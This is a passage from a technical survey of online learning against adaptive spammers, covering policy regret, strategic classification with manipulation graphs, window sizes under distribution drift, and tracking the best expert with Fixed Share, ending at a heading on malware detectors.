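Ordinary regret compares the learner with other filters on the mail the spammer sent in response to the learner, but a spammer facing those filters would have sent different mail. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this comparison describes an impossible situation where the attacker reacts to the filters the learner used while the learner uses a different one.

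A learner can even achieve low regret by provoking the attacker. Suppose that whenever the learner uses filter A, the attacker's next message fools every filter in the class. A learner that always uses A errs in every round after the first, but its regret is at most 1, because every other filter would also have erred on those messages.

Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which lets the attacker react to the alternative too:

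policy regret = learner's expected loss − min over h in H of the loss if the learner had used h in every round.

Against an oblivious adversary the two kinds of regret are equal. Against an adaptive one they can be as far apart as possible.

### A first move that the attacker never forgives

Suppose the learner has two filters, A and B. Before the game, the attacker works out which one the learner is more likely to use first and secretly marks it. Neither filter errs in the first round. In every later round, both filters err if the learner used the marked filter first, and neither errs if it used the other.

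The learner starts with the marked filter with probability at least ½, so its expected number of mistakes is at least (T − 1)/2. Using the other filter throughout would have caused none. Over a million rounds, the expected policy regret is about 500,000 or more. The ordinary regret is zero, because the two filters have the same loss in every round. No learner can avoid this policy regret, because it must make its first choice before it gets any feedback. With 1,024 filters, the attacker can punish every first choice except the least likely one, which raises the expected policy regret to at least 99.9% of the rounds.

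A less contrived attacker defeats Exp3, the version of Hedge for learners that see only the loss of the filter they used. This attacker simulates Exp3 and gives each filter a loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will pick it next, so it mainly targets the filters Exp3 is most likely to use. Exp3's probabilities move towards equality, and with ten filters it keeps losing about 0.1 per round. A learner that stayed with one filter would lose less and less, because the simulated Exp3 would become less and less likely to pick that filter.

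### Holding each filter for a block of rounds

Both attackers rely on an unlimited memory. An attacker has memory m if its behaviour in each round depends only on the current filter and those used in the previous m rounds. Arora and colleagues show that a learner can keep its policy regret low against such an attacker by changing filters less often. They take any learner with a guarantee on ordinary regret and make it keep each filter for a block of τ rounds, with τ greater than m. The learner then receives its average loss over the block and treats the block as one round.

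After the first m rounds of a block, the attacker remembers only the current filter, so it behaves as if the learner had never used any other. The rest of the block measures exactly the loss that policy regret asks about. If the original learner's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the new learner's policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret over T/τ blocks, with each block counted as τ rounds. The second term covers the first m rounds of each block, when the attacker may still be reacting to the previous filter. The third covers an unfinished last block.

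For Exp3 with ten filters, R(J) is about 12.7√J, or 12,700 mistakes over a million rounds. Against an attacker with memory 10, the best block length is about 135 rounds, and the bound on policy regret is 222,000, or 22% of the rounds. The bound grows as T^(2/3), more slowly than the number of rounds T, so its share of the rounds falls to 4.8% after 100 million rounds.

The drawback is that the defender keeps a filter in place for 135 rounds even if a spammer has found a hole in it. Bounded memory is also an odd assumption about a spammer, who can keep a file of everything that has worked. It better describes a program that retunes itself on its latest results. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead lets the attacker remember everything but limits the total size of its reactions to order √T. The attacker who keeps punishing the defender for its first move exceeds that limit.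 An attacker who remembers only one round may also exceed it if it reacts strongly to each change of filter.

For games where each action also changes the players' situation, *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that bounding the attacker's memory is not enough, and that the attacker must also respond by the same rule throughout. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) builds this requirement into its definition, under which the attacker's response stays fixed once the learner has repeated one policy m times.

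### Senders who want to be accepted

The simplest reactive opponent remembers nothing and makes its best response to the classifier in front of it. This is the subject of strategic classification, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016 with applicants for loans and university places in mind. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, apply it to spam. Each round of the online game has four steps:

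1. The learner publishes a classifier.
2. The adversary picks a sender, whose message has true features x and a true label, honest or spam.
3. The sender may change x to some other v, which doesn't change the label.
4. The learner sees v and the label, but never x. It errs if it accepted spam or refused honest mail.

Acceptance is worth 1 to every sender, and each change to a message has a cost. A sender whose message would be refused makes the lowest-cost change that gets it accepted, if that cost is at most 1. Otherwise, the sender leaves the message alone. If the cost is proportional to distance, the furthest distance worth moving is the sender's movement budget, α. Alternatively, a manipulation graph lists the possible changes, with an edge from each x to every v that a sender could turn it into.

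The attackers in the perturbation games of the earlier sections want the classifier to be wrong. These senders want it to say yes, and honest senders adapt as well as spammers. The learner's benchmark is Stackelberg regret, named after an economic model in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds:

Stackelberg regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the fewest mistakes that any single classifier in H would have made if the same senders had responded to that classifier.

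This is a limited form of policy regret. It accounts for the different messages each sender would have written under a different classifier, but not for spammers who would have quit or new ones who would have started.

### An example on a line

Suppose a filter gives each message a trust score and accepts it if the score reaches a published threshold. An honest sender starts with a score of 1 and a spammer with 0.5, and each can raise the score by up to 0.5. If the threshold is 1.25, the honest sender raises its score to 1.25 and the filter accepts its message. The spammer could reach only 1, so it doesn't try. The filter makes no mistakes at any threshold above 1 and up to 1.5.

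No threshold could classify every possible version of both messages correctly. In a perturbation game, the attacker can give the honest message any score from 0.5 to 1.5 and the spam any score from 0 to 1, and these ranges overlap. The problem becomes easy if we assume that senders act in their own interest.

The right bar is also easy to learn on a line if one of the 1,024 whole-number bars makes no mistakes. If the learner accepts spam, the spammer could reach the current bar, so the right bar is higher. If it refuses honest mail, the sender could not reach the current bar, so the right bar is lower. The learner halves the list of possible bars with each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes, as in the ordinary game, without needing to know the budget.

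### How the perceptron fails

The perceptron is a classic online algorithm for linear classifiers. When each message has a single score x, the algorithm keeps two numbers, w and b, both initially 0, and accepts the message if wx + b ≥ 0. After accepting spam, it subtracts x from w and 1 from b. After refusing honest mail, it adds the same amounts. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020) show in *The Strategic Perceptron* that this algorithm can keep making mistakes forever against the two senders above.

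Suppose the first message is spam with a score of −1. The perceptron accepts it and updates to w = 1 and b = −1, so it now accepts only scores of at least 1. The spammer with a score of 0.5 moves up to 1 and is accepted. The next update gives w = 0 and b = −2, which refuses every score, so the honest sender, at 1, cannot get in by moving. After refusing the honest message, the perceptron returns to w = 1 and b = −1. If the two senders keep alternating, it misclassifies every message. It receives the score 1 with both labels, and its input does not include the spam's original score of 0.5.

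In several dimensions, the perceptron accepts points on one side of a boundary. Ahmadi and colleagues change it in two ways. First, they move the boundary outwards by α, the farthest a sender can move a point. Senders who alter a message then stop exactly on the new boundary. Second, when the learner finds spam there, it moves the point back by the full α before updating. The spammer may have moved it less than that, but moving it back too far is harmless because it only takes the point deeper into the spam side. Honest points need no correction because their senders moved them further into the honest side.

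If a boundary through the origin separates the unaltered points with a margin γ, and no point is further than R from the origin, the ordinary perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes when no sender alters their point. The strategic perceptron makes at most ((R + α)/γ)² mistakes even when every sender may do so. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the bound rises from 100 to 225. Ahmadi and colleagues also treat boundaries that don't pass through the origin, costs that the learner has to discover, and senders with different budgets, provided the budgets differ by at most γ/2, which is 0.05 in this example. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) extends the method to other ways of measuring distance.

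### Two regrets that cannot both be small

Hedge fails too if it scores each filter on the altered mail. Chen and colleagues prove this with two linear filters, h and h′, and mail from a fixed distribution. The error rates depend on which filter the senders were trying to satisfy:

| | Mail written for h | Mail written for h′ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of h | 20% | 90% |
| Errors of h′ | 5% | 25% |

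The 90% arises because three quarters of the mail comes from honest senders who fall just short of h's boundary. When h is in use, they make a small change and are accepted. They change nothing when h′ is in use because it accepts them as they are, so h appears to refuse them all when tested on that mail.

When attackers respond to the classifier in use, h errs 20% of the time and h′ errs 25%. But h′ has the lower error rate in both columns, so Hedge would settle on it. Hedge would then have almost no ordinary regret but make about 250,000 mistakes in a million rounds, compared with 200,000 for a learner that stays with h. That learner would have an ordinary regret of 150,000. In this example, if a learner's average regret of either kind tends to zero, its regret of the other kind grows in proportion to T.

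The learner therefore has to score each filter on the mail that senders would have written for it, but it receives only mail written for the filter in use. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Grinder, uses the movement budget δ to do this for some of the filters. The original message is within δ of the one received, so any other version the sender could have written is within 2δ of the one received. If a filter's boundary is more than 2δ from the received message, the filter would have classified all these versions the same way, and the learner can score it without having used it. Grinder's regret is of order √T, up to a factor that depends on how finely the senders' responses divide the set of filters. In bad cases that factor makes the bound as large as T.

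### Manipulation graphs

Many changes to a message, such as replacing a word, can't be measured as a distance. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, represent them by a graph and find that halving fails. Suppose an honest sender has a plain message and can recast it in any of 20 formats. The class contains 20 filters, each of which accepts a different one of these formats and nothing else. Each format gets only one vote of 20, so the majority vote rejects everything. This mistake doesn't rule out any filter, because the sender would have used whichever format that filter accepts. The learner will therefore make the same mistake every time the sender returns.

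The remedy is to accept on a minority vote. Let Δ be the largest number of alternatives that any message has. The learner accepts a message if at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining filters accept it. If it accepts spam, it removes all the filters that voted for acceptance, which is at least that fraction. If it refuses an honest message, the sender had no acceptable alternative and so left it unaltered. Each of the at most Δ + 1 versions available then had less than a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the votes, so at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the filters refuse them all, and the learner removes those. The right filter always survives, and the number of mistakes is at most

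(Δ + 2) ln|H|.

For 1,024 filters and Δ = 20, that is 152 mistakes, compared with 10 for halving in the ordinary game. Some dependence on Δ is unavoidable for a learner that doesn't randomise. With the 20 formats, if the learner accepts plain messages, the adversary sends spam that its sender has converted from one of the formats to plain text. Only one filter would have accepted the original, and the learner can't tell which. Ahmadi and colleagues use this graph to force Δ − 1 mistakes.

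For text, Δ is very large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word message has 199,980 neighbours that differ from it in one word. The bound for the linear filter with 10,000 word weights is then 44 billion mistakes. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) replaces |H| and Δ with a single measure of the class and the graph together, which can be much smaller.

If no filter is perfect, the bound becomes e(Δ + 2)(ln|H| + B), where B is the number of mistakes the best filter would have made. On some graphs, an adversary can force ΔB mistakes on any learner that doesn't randomise. With Δ = 20, the adversary can make such a learner err in every round if the best filter errs in 5% of them.

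### Publishing or hiding the classifier

Randomising overcomes this obstacle, but only if the learner announces the result of its random draw before the sender responds. Suppose it picks one of the 20 format filters at random. An honest sender who knows the draw uses the right format and always gets in, while one who has to guess fails 95% of the time. Publishing the draw doesn't help a spammer whose message starts in one of the formats, who gets in 5% of the time either way. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that an adversary can still force ΔB/2 mistakes on some graphs if the draw is hidden, but that the average regret tends to zero for any Δ if it is published.

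Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, reduce the regret with a published draw to order √(T log|H|), the same order as Hedge's regret in the ordinary game. A learner restricted to filters from H cannot always match this.

When one member of H is perfect, Hutton and colleagues add a filter that accepts everything. Nobody has a reason to alter a message while this open filter is in use, so the learner sees the original message and can remove every filter that would have misclassified it. In each round the learner uses the open filter with a small probability p, and otherwise a random member of the remaining list. If a share s of the list would err in some round, a random member errs with probability s, while using the open filter in that round would remove that share from the list. The shares therefore add up to at most (ln|H|)/p on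 average. Adding the open rounds gives at most pT + (ln|H|)/p mistakes, or 2√(T ln|H|) with the best p. For a million filters, a million rounds and Δ = 1,000, this is 7,434 mistakes, compared with 13,843 for the minority vote. The advantage disappears in much longer games. Hutton and colleagues prove that no learner, randomised or not, can in general avoid a number of mistakes of order Δ times the Littlestone dimension.

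About 3,700 of those rounds use a published filter that accepts everything. This does little harm in the model, because the adversary chooses one sender per round before the draw, but a real spammer who read the published filter would send everything at once.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study what happens if the learner keeps its current classifier secret. Senders then respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, in which each classifier counts γ times as much as the one after it. If the learner has long accepted format L and switches to format R, then with γ = 0.99 honest senders keep using L for 69 rounds, and the learner refuses them all. The learner also learns less from a refusal, because the sender may have altered the message in the mistaken belief that it would help. Shao and colleagues show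 that secrecy can multiply the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or by the largest number of messages that senders can turn into the same one. Their algorithm resembles the block method for policy regret. It keeps each classifier until that classifier has made a fixed number of mistakes, 111 for γ = 0.99, which gives senders time to update their beliefs.

The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) reports that hiding a classifier can either raise or lower its error. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) consider a learner that publishes a list of classifiers and promises to use one of them. They compare it to an employer who announces that an interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. Cautious applicants prepare only if they can pass both tests, and a well-chosen list deters more unqualified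 applicants than qualified ones. The best list can give higher accuracy than either full disclosure or complete secrecy. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume a fixed population that always prepares for the worst case, but a spammer who can send a different version of a message for each filter on the list doesn't need to do that.

Whether a defender should publish the current classifier depends mainly on whether honest users adapt to it. In the example with formats L and R, all the extra mistakes are refusals of honest senders who had adapted to an outdated rule. When only attackers alter their inputs, as with most malware, outdated information can only hinder them, so there is little reason to publish. However, the classifier may not stay secret, since Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can reconstruct a fixed linear filter by sending it test messages.

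### Misjudging the attacker

The guarantees depend on knowing what senders can do and what they want. On the line, halving works when the senders' shared budget is unknown, but not when the spammer's budget is much larger than the honest sender's. If the spammer at 0.5 could move by 1.1 and the honest sender at 1 could move only by 0.5, the spammer could reach any bar that the honest sender could, so no bar would classify both correctly.

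Assuming too many possible changes in the graph is safer than assuming too few. Ahmadi and colleagues adapt the minority vote to a graph that contains every change attackers can make and some they can't. The bound stays the same, except that Δ now refers to the larger graph. According to earlier work that Hutton and colleagues cite, an attacker can force a learner that knows nothing about the graph to make a number of mistakes proportional to |H|. Such a learner can't have a logarithmic bound for the million filters above.

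A wrong assumption about aims can do more damage. The minority vote treats every honest message it refuses as unaltered. A saboteur could alter a harmless message until the filter refuses it, then let the learner find out that it was harmless. The learner would then remove every filter that refuses all the neighbours of the altered version. This might include the perfect filter, in which case the mistake bound would no longer hold. Shao and colleagues' method for senders who make pointless changes protects against this as long as the graph is right, but with Δ = 20 in both directions it multiplies the order of the bound by about 20.

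Attackers may also learn gradually instead of responding perfectly. Shao and colleagues find that if senders use some common learning rules, they can cause infinitely many mistakes even when a perfect classifier exists. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game with M actions in which finding the best action to commit to takes exponentially many rounds in M against one type of learning opponent, but only polynomially many against another. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) aims to replace the perfectly rational sender with a more realistic one.

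Even a correct estimate of the cost of gaming a classifier may not stay correct. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose present decisions affect the future cost of gaming in a way the firm can't predict exactly. It cites evidence that lax oversight makes manipulation cheaper and more common. A spam filter that lets a trick work for long enough could have the same effect if spammers turn the trick into a tool that anyone can buy.

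## Distributions that drift: how much of the past to keep

Models of strategic senders have to specify why people alter their messages. The theory of drifting distributions assumes only a limit on how fast the data change, whatever the reason. This is enough to work out how many past examples a classifier should learn from when old examples gradually go out of date.

### Drift in inputs and drift in labels

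*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. Virtual drift changes only the distribution of inputs, while real drift changes the probability of a label given the input. If spammers switch from advertising pills to watches, and both were always spam, the drift is virtual. If fraudsters start copying a bank's notices word for word, the drift is real, because a text that used to be harmless is now probably harmful.

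The drift rate D is the most that the probability of any event can change from one round to the next, where an event is any set of labelled inputs. If spam makes up 30% of the mail and all spammers switch to a new trick at once, the distribution changes by 0.3. If one spammer in a hundred switches each day, and 1,000 messages arrive per day, the rate is about 0.000003 per message. The midpoint attack on thresholds is an extreme case of input drift. One threshold labels every input correctly throughout, but each round puts all the probability on a new score, so D is 1.

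### The window trade-off

Suppose the examples are independent, the drift rate is at most D, and the learner uses the classifier in H with the fewest errors on the last w examples. If H has VC dimension d, the error rates measured on w examples differ from the true averages over the window by about √(d/w). Those averages may in turn differ from the current error rates by up to wD, because the oldest examples are w rounds old. Ignoring constant factors, the learner's error exceeds that of the best classifier in H by about

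√(d/w) + wD.

For d = 10 and D = 0.00001, the two terms are as follows:

| Window w | Sampling error √(d/w) | Drift error wD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.317 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window, w = (d/4D²)^(1/3), which is about 2,900 here. The error at that window is 3(dD/4)^(1/3), or about 1.9(dD)^(1/3). If D rises to 0.001, the best window shrinks to 136 examples and the error rises to 0.41, little better than random guessing. Under steady drift the error stays at the same level however long the filter runs, whereas with a fixed distribution it would tend to zero as data accumulated.

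Large classes tolerate very little drift. A linear filter with 10,000 word weights needs a window of about 2.2 million messages to come within 0.1 of the best such filter, and the distribution can change by only about 3% over that window.

Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, gave conditions on how fast the distribution of examples may change for a learner to succeed. Barve and Long, in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved that a learner can keep its excess error below ε if D is at most of order ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and that it cannot do so in general unless D is at most of order ε³/d. Long later removed the logarithm, as Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) recount in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. The smallest excess error a learner can guarantee in general is therefore of order (dD)^(1/3).

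### A moving target without noise

Smaller errors are possible if each round has a correct classifier in H, even if that classifier changes between rounds. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, assumed that the inputs come from a fixed distribution and that an adversary chooses the correct classifier for each round. Successive classifiers may disagree on at most a share D of the inputs. Without this limit, the adversary could in effect label at random.

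Their learner also picks the classifier with the fewest errors on recent examples. In the realizable setting, the sampling error is only about d/w, so the total error is about d/w + wD. The best window is then √(d/D), with an error of 2√(dD). For d = 10 and D = 0.00001, the best window is 1,000 examples and the error is 0.02, compared with 0.09 before. For D = 0.001, the error is 0.2 instead of 0.41. Helmbold and Long's own bound is larger by a logarithmic factor. They also proved that for linear classifiers in n dimensions, no algorithm can keep its error below ε if D exceeds a constant times ε²/n.

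Their lower bound uses a class that amounts to n separate thresholds, each in its own cell of width 1/n. A rough calculation explains the square root. The learner learns more about a threshold only when an input lands in the part of its cell that is still in doubt. If that part has width u, such an input arrives about once every 1/u rounds. In that time the threshold can move by D/(nu), assuming the drift is spread evenly over the cells. So u can't shrink much below √(D/n), the value at which u = D/(nu), and the total over n cells is √(nD).

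Barve and Long found a similar limit of order ε²/(d log(1/ε)) when one classifier is right throughout and only the inputs drift. Any classifier that agrees with all past examples is then good enough, so the learner doesn't need a window. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* gives an algorithm for when the inputs and the correct classifier both drift. Its error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible when only one of them drifts.

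### Choosing the window without knowing the rate

A defender who sets w in advance needs to know D, which is rarely possible. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives a learner that chooses its window from the data, for moving targets without noise. It uses roughly the longest window on which some classifier in H makes at most d errors, up to logarithmic factors. No single classifier fits a window that well if the target has moved a lot within it, so the learner shortens its window after a sudden change and lengthens it again when the target moves little.

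This doesn't work if even the best classifier makes many errors, because those errors may have nothing to do with drift. The learner can't measure the drift directly either, since it sees only one example from each round's distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal solved this problem with a procedure that doubles the window:

1. Start with a window of r = 1.
2. Find the classifier in H whose error rates on the last r and the last 2r examples differ most.
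3. If the difference is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is the sampling error, about √(d/r), double r and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and train on the last r examples.

If the difference is small, doubling the window adds little drift error and reduces the sampling error by a factor of √2. If the difference exceeds 4S(r), chance alone can't explain it, so the distribution must have changed appreciably within the last 2r rounds, and a longer window would not be much better. The search in step 2 is an ordinary training problem. If the class contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, the learner flips the labels of the newer half of the examples and looks for the classifier with the fewest errors on all 2r.

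The resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window chosen with full knowledge of the drift, apart from a very small extra term. Without drift, the learner uses at least about half of its data. It can also use a long history when the data change constantly but never move far. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example with thresholds in which the wrong labels alternate between two narrow ranges of scores. The distribution changes by D in every round, but no past distribution is more than D from the current one. With D = 0.001, a learner that assumes steady drift in one direction would use about 80 examples and expect an error of 0.24, while the adaptive learner's error falls towards the order of 0.001 as its history grows.

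However, the proof multiplies the sampling error by a constant factor of 21, so for d = 10 it guarantees nothing for windows shorter than 4,410 examples, even though the best window in the table above was 2,900. Mazzetto and Upfal also use a worst-case formula for the sampling error. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) instead estimates this error from the data, for the simpler task of learning how often each symbol in a set occurs.

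Engineers often use simpler drift detectors. Khan and Sadaoui compare 15 methods for handling drift. A typical detector monitors the classifier's errors and retrains it on recent examples when errors become too frequent. The Early Drift Detection Method, for example, tracks the number of examples between consecutive errors. It adds two standard deviations to the average gap and compares the result with its highest value so far. When the result falls below 95% of that value, the method starts saving examples, and below 90% it resets the classifier and retrains it. These detectors need labels and respond only after the classifier has started to fail.

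### Tracking the best expert

The window results assume independent examples from distributions that don't depend on what the learner does. Regret bounds don't need this assumption, but ordinary regret compares the learner with a single fixed classifier, which may be a poor standard when the data change. Suppose over 10,000 rounds filter A is always right in the first half and always wrong in the second, and filter B is the reverse. Hedge gives A almost all the weight by the halfway point and needs the entire second half to undo this, so it makes about 5,000 mistakes. Its regret is almost zero because each filter also makes 5,000 mistakes, but a learner that switched from A to B at the halfway point would have made none.

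Dynamic regret uses such a switching learner as its benchmark:

dynamic regret = learner's loss − loss of a comparator that may change from round to round.

According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth were the first to study the case where the best expert changes over time. Their Fixed Share algorithm adds one step to Hedge. After each round, it updates the weights as Hedge does and rescales them to add up to 1. It then takes a fraction α of every weight and divides the total equally among all N experts:

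new weight = (1 − α) × Hedge's weight + α/N.

No expert's weight can therefore fall below α/N. With α = 1/10,000 and two filters, B keeps a weight of at least 0.00005 while A is ahead. With η at about 0.096, the best value for one switch, B catches up within 103 rounds of the change instead of 5,000.

The guarantee follows from counting. A comparator that switches k times corresponds to one of N(N − 1)^k × C(T − 1, k) sequences of experts, where C(T − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose the k switching times. Hedge could treat each sequence as an expert, and its regret depends only on the logarithm of their number. Fixed Share has essentially the same bound with just N weights:

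dynamic regret ≤ √((T/2) × [(k + 1) ln N + k ln(eT/k)]).

The terms with ln N account for not knowing which expert comes next, and the last term for not knowing when the switches happen. With 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is:

| Switches k | Bound on dynamic regret | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 186 | 2% |
| 10 | 881 | 9% |
| 100 | 2,511 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 7,156 | 72% |

For 1,000 switches, guessing by coin toss has a better guarantee. Some other losses, such as the logarithmic loss for probability forecasts, allow better guarantees. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) gives a regret bound of order m log(T/m) for Fixed Share with such losses, where m is the number of stretches between switches.

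These bounds require the learner to set α close to k/T, as *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) also finds, and adjust η to match. If it tunes both for 10 switches and 100 occur, the bound rises from 2,511 to about 4,400. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes AdaNormalHedge, an alternative by Luo and Schapire that needs no such settings.

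### A budget for change

Counting switches treats a tiny change the same as a complete reversal. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, measure the size of the changes instead. For a set of filters, they take the largest change in any filter's expected loss from each round to the next, and add these changes up over the game. The variation budget V limits this total. If the drift rate is at most D, then V is at most DT.

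Besbes and colleagues turn an algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low dynamic regret by restarting it at regular intervals. With restarts every b rounds, the bound for Hedge is

(T/b) × √(b ln N / 2) + 2bV.

The first term adds up the ordinary regret over the T/b batches. The second covers the difference between the best fixed filter in each batch and the best filter in each round. Frequent restarts increase the first term and reduce the second, much as a short window does.

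With 1,024 filters, a million rounds and a budget of V = 10 (D = 0.00001), the best batch length is about 1,300 rounds and the bound is about 78,000 mistakes, or 7.8% of rounds. With V = 1,000 (D = 0.001), the best batch length is 60 rounds and the bound is 36% of rounds. In general, the bound grows as V^(1/3)T^(2/3), so the average per round grows as D^(1/3), the same rate as in the window trade-off.

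Besbes and colleagues proved that no algorithm can beat this rate for general convex costs when feedback is noisy. The adversary in their proof makes many small changes. For V = 10, it could divide the million rounds into batches of about 2,150 and secretly make one of two filters, chosen by coin toss in each batch, 2% better than the other. Each batch ends before the learner has enough evidence to tell which filter is better.

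The learner needs to know V to choose the length of its batches. If it prepares for V = 10 and the true value is 1,000, the bound exceeds the number of rounds. *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret* (2026) uses the slope of the last loss function to forecast the next slope. The regret then depends on how much the slopes change and on the path length, the total distance the comparator moves. This can reduce the regret if the losses change smoothly, but an attacker can make the last round a poor predictor of the next.

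### Good performance on every interval

Fixed Share can also guarantee low regret within a single stretch of the game. Every expert starts the stretch with a weight of at least α/N, so the learner can catch up with whichever expert is best there. With 1,024 experts, a million rounds and α equal to one in a million, the regret on any stretch of 10,000 rounds is at most 322 if η is tuned for that length. With the same η, however, the bound for a stretch of 100 rounds is 163, which is useless because it exceeds the number of rounds. The bound for the whole game is about 16,300, compared with 1,862 for Hedge.

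Strongly adaptive methods keep regret low on intervals of every length at once. *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (2026) credits Daniely and colleagues with a 2015 method based on geometric covering intervals. The learner divides the game into blocks of one round, then separately into blocks of two, four, eight, and so on, and runs a fresh copy of an ordinary algorithm, such as Hedge, in every block. With a million rounds, about 20 copies are active at any time. A second algorithm combines their predictions, giving more weight to copies that have recently done well.

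Any interval splits into a few of these blocks. For example, rounds 5 to 14 split into round 5, rounds 6 and 7, rounds 8 to 11, rounds 12 and 13, and round 14. At the start of each block, a copy restarts with a step size suited to the block's length. The learner's regret on an interval of length I is therefore of order √I, up to logarithmic factors.

Lijun Zhang and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a guarantee also limits dynamic regret. Their proof divides the game into intervals according to how much the losses changed, but the learner never needs to find these intervals, so it doesn't have to know V.

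Adapting is harder when the learner sees only the loss of the filter it used. A filter that was poor may have improved, and the learner finds out only by trying it again. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proves that a single learner that tries to match the best possible rate for every budget must, in some cases, fall short by a factor of order (T/N)^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of filters. With ten filters and a million rounds, (T/N)^(1/4) is about 18.

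### An attacker who sets the pace

All these guarantees are useful only if the total amount of change grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Besbes and colleagues prove that if V grows in proportion to T, every learner's dynamic regret does too. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a broader class of problems. An attacker who fools two filters in alternate rounds causes a switch in every round. If the attacker instead picks the filter at random each time, no learner can guarantee low dynamic regret.

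Besbes and colleagues argue that most applications are not nearly as hostile as the adversary in ordinary online learning, but a spammer is, and can change tricks at will. If the best of 1,024 filters changes every 100 messages, Fixed Share's bound stays at about 25% of messages however long the game lasts. The bound is about 3% if the best filter changes every 10,000 messages. A defender therefore gains by making new tricks harder to develop, even if every trick works at first. The calculation assumes that some filter in the set stops each trick.

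Only one of the two kinds of guarantee covers an attacker who times changes in response to the learner. Helmbold and Long's adversary fixes the whole sequence of correct classifiers before any inputs are drawn, so their result doesn't cover a spammer who watches the filter and changes tactics when it is most vulnerable. Mazzetto and Upfal's result doesn't either, because they assume that each example is independent of the earlier ones. The results of Besbes and colleagues do cover an adversary who reacts to the learner's past moves, but only if the changes stay within the budget, and a real attacker could exceed it.

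A short window also makes poisoning easier. An attacker who sends 290 messages supplies 10% of a 2,900-message window but only 0.03% of a million-message history.

The defender may be less free to change than the attacker. *When Is Tracking Affordable?* (2026) studies a learner whose total movement is limited, as it might be if an operator has to test every change to a filter. If the limit is below some small fraction of the comparator's path length, regret can grow in proportion to T, even when an unrestricted learner could keep up with the comparator. If the limit grows faster than the path length, gradient descent with suitably chosen steps makes the average regret tend to zero.

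### Attacks that return

Khan and Sadaoui list recurrent drift, in which an earlier pattern reappears, as a separate type. Their example is seasonal spending, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately by waiting until the filter has forgotten an old trick and then reusing it.

With the 1,024 integer thresholds, an attacker can make a halving learner repeat its mistakes if the learner remembers only the last 2,900 messages. The attacker forces ten mistakes, as before, then sends 2,900 harmless messages with a score of 0. Every rule passes these, so the learner gains no information from them, but they push the ten informative messages out of its window. The attacker then sends those ten again. Because the correct rule never changes, forgetting only adds mistakes: over a million messages the attacker can force about 3,400, while a learner that kept everything would make ten.

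Discarding old examples is useful when their labels may have become wrong. If a program that was malicious last year is still malicious today, the learner can keep it as an example even though attackers have moved on to other programs. The choice is harder when no classifier available to the learner stops both the old attack and the new one. Keeping old examples then makes the classifier less effective against current traffic, while discarding them exposes it to the old attack.

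A defender can avoid this conflict by storing old filters as experts. Fixed Share keeps every expert but loses the record of how well each one did. When it moves weight to other experts, it gives them all the same share, so a filter that stopped last month's attack gets no more than one that has never worked. The bound grows by ln N with every switch, including a return to a filter the learner has used before.

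*Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) studies comparators that switch often among only a few experts. Its learner shares weight among experts according to how much each had in the past, so experts that once did well recover faster. The resulting bound is better than Fixed Share's for any small set of at least two experts, under mild conditions on N.

Counting sequences again shows roughly how much memory can help. Suppose an attacker alternates between two tricks, each stopped by a different one of the 1,024 filters, and switches 100 times in 10,000 rounds. Running Hedge on every sequence that alternates between two filters would give a regret of at most about 1,700, compared with 2,511 for Fixed Share. Nearly all the remaining regret comes from not knowing when the attacker will switch, which the learner can't predict from past attacks if the attacker chooses the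 times at random.

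## Malware and intrusion detectors: late labels and poisoned updates

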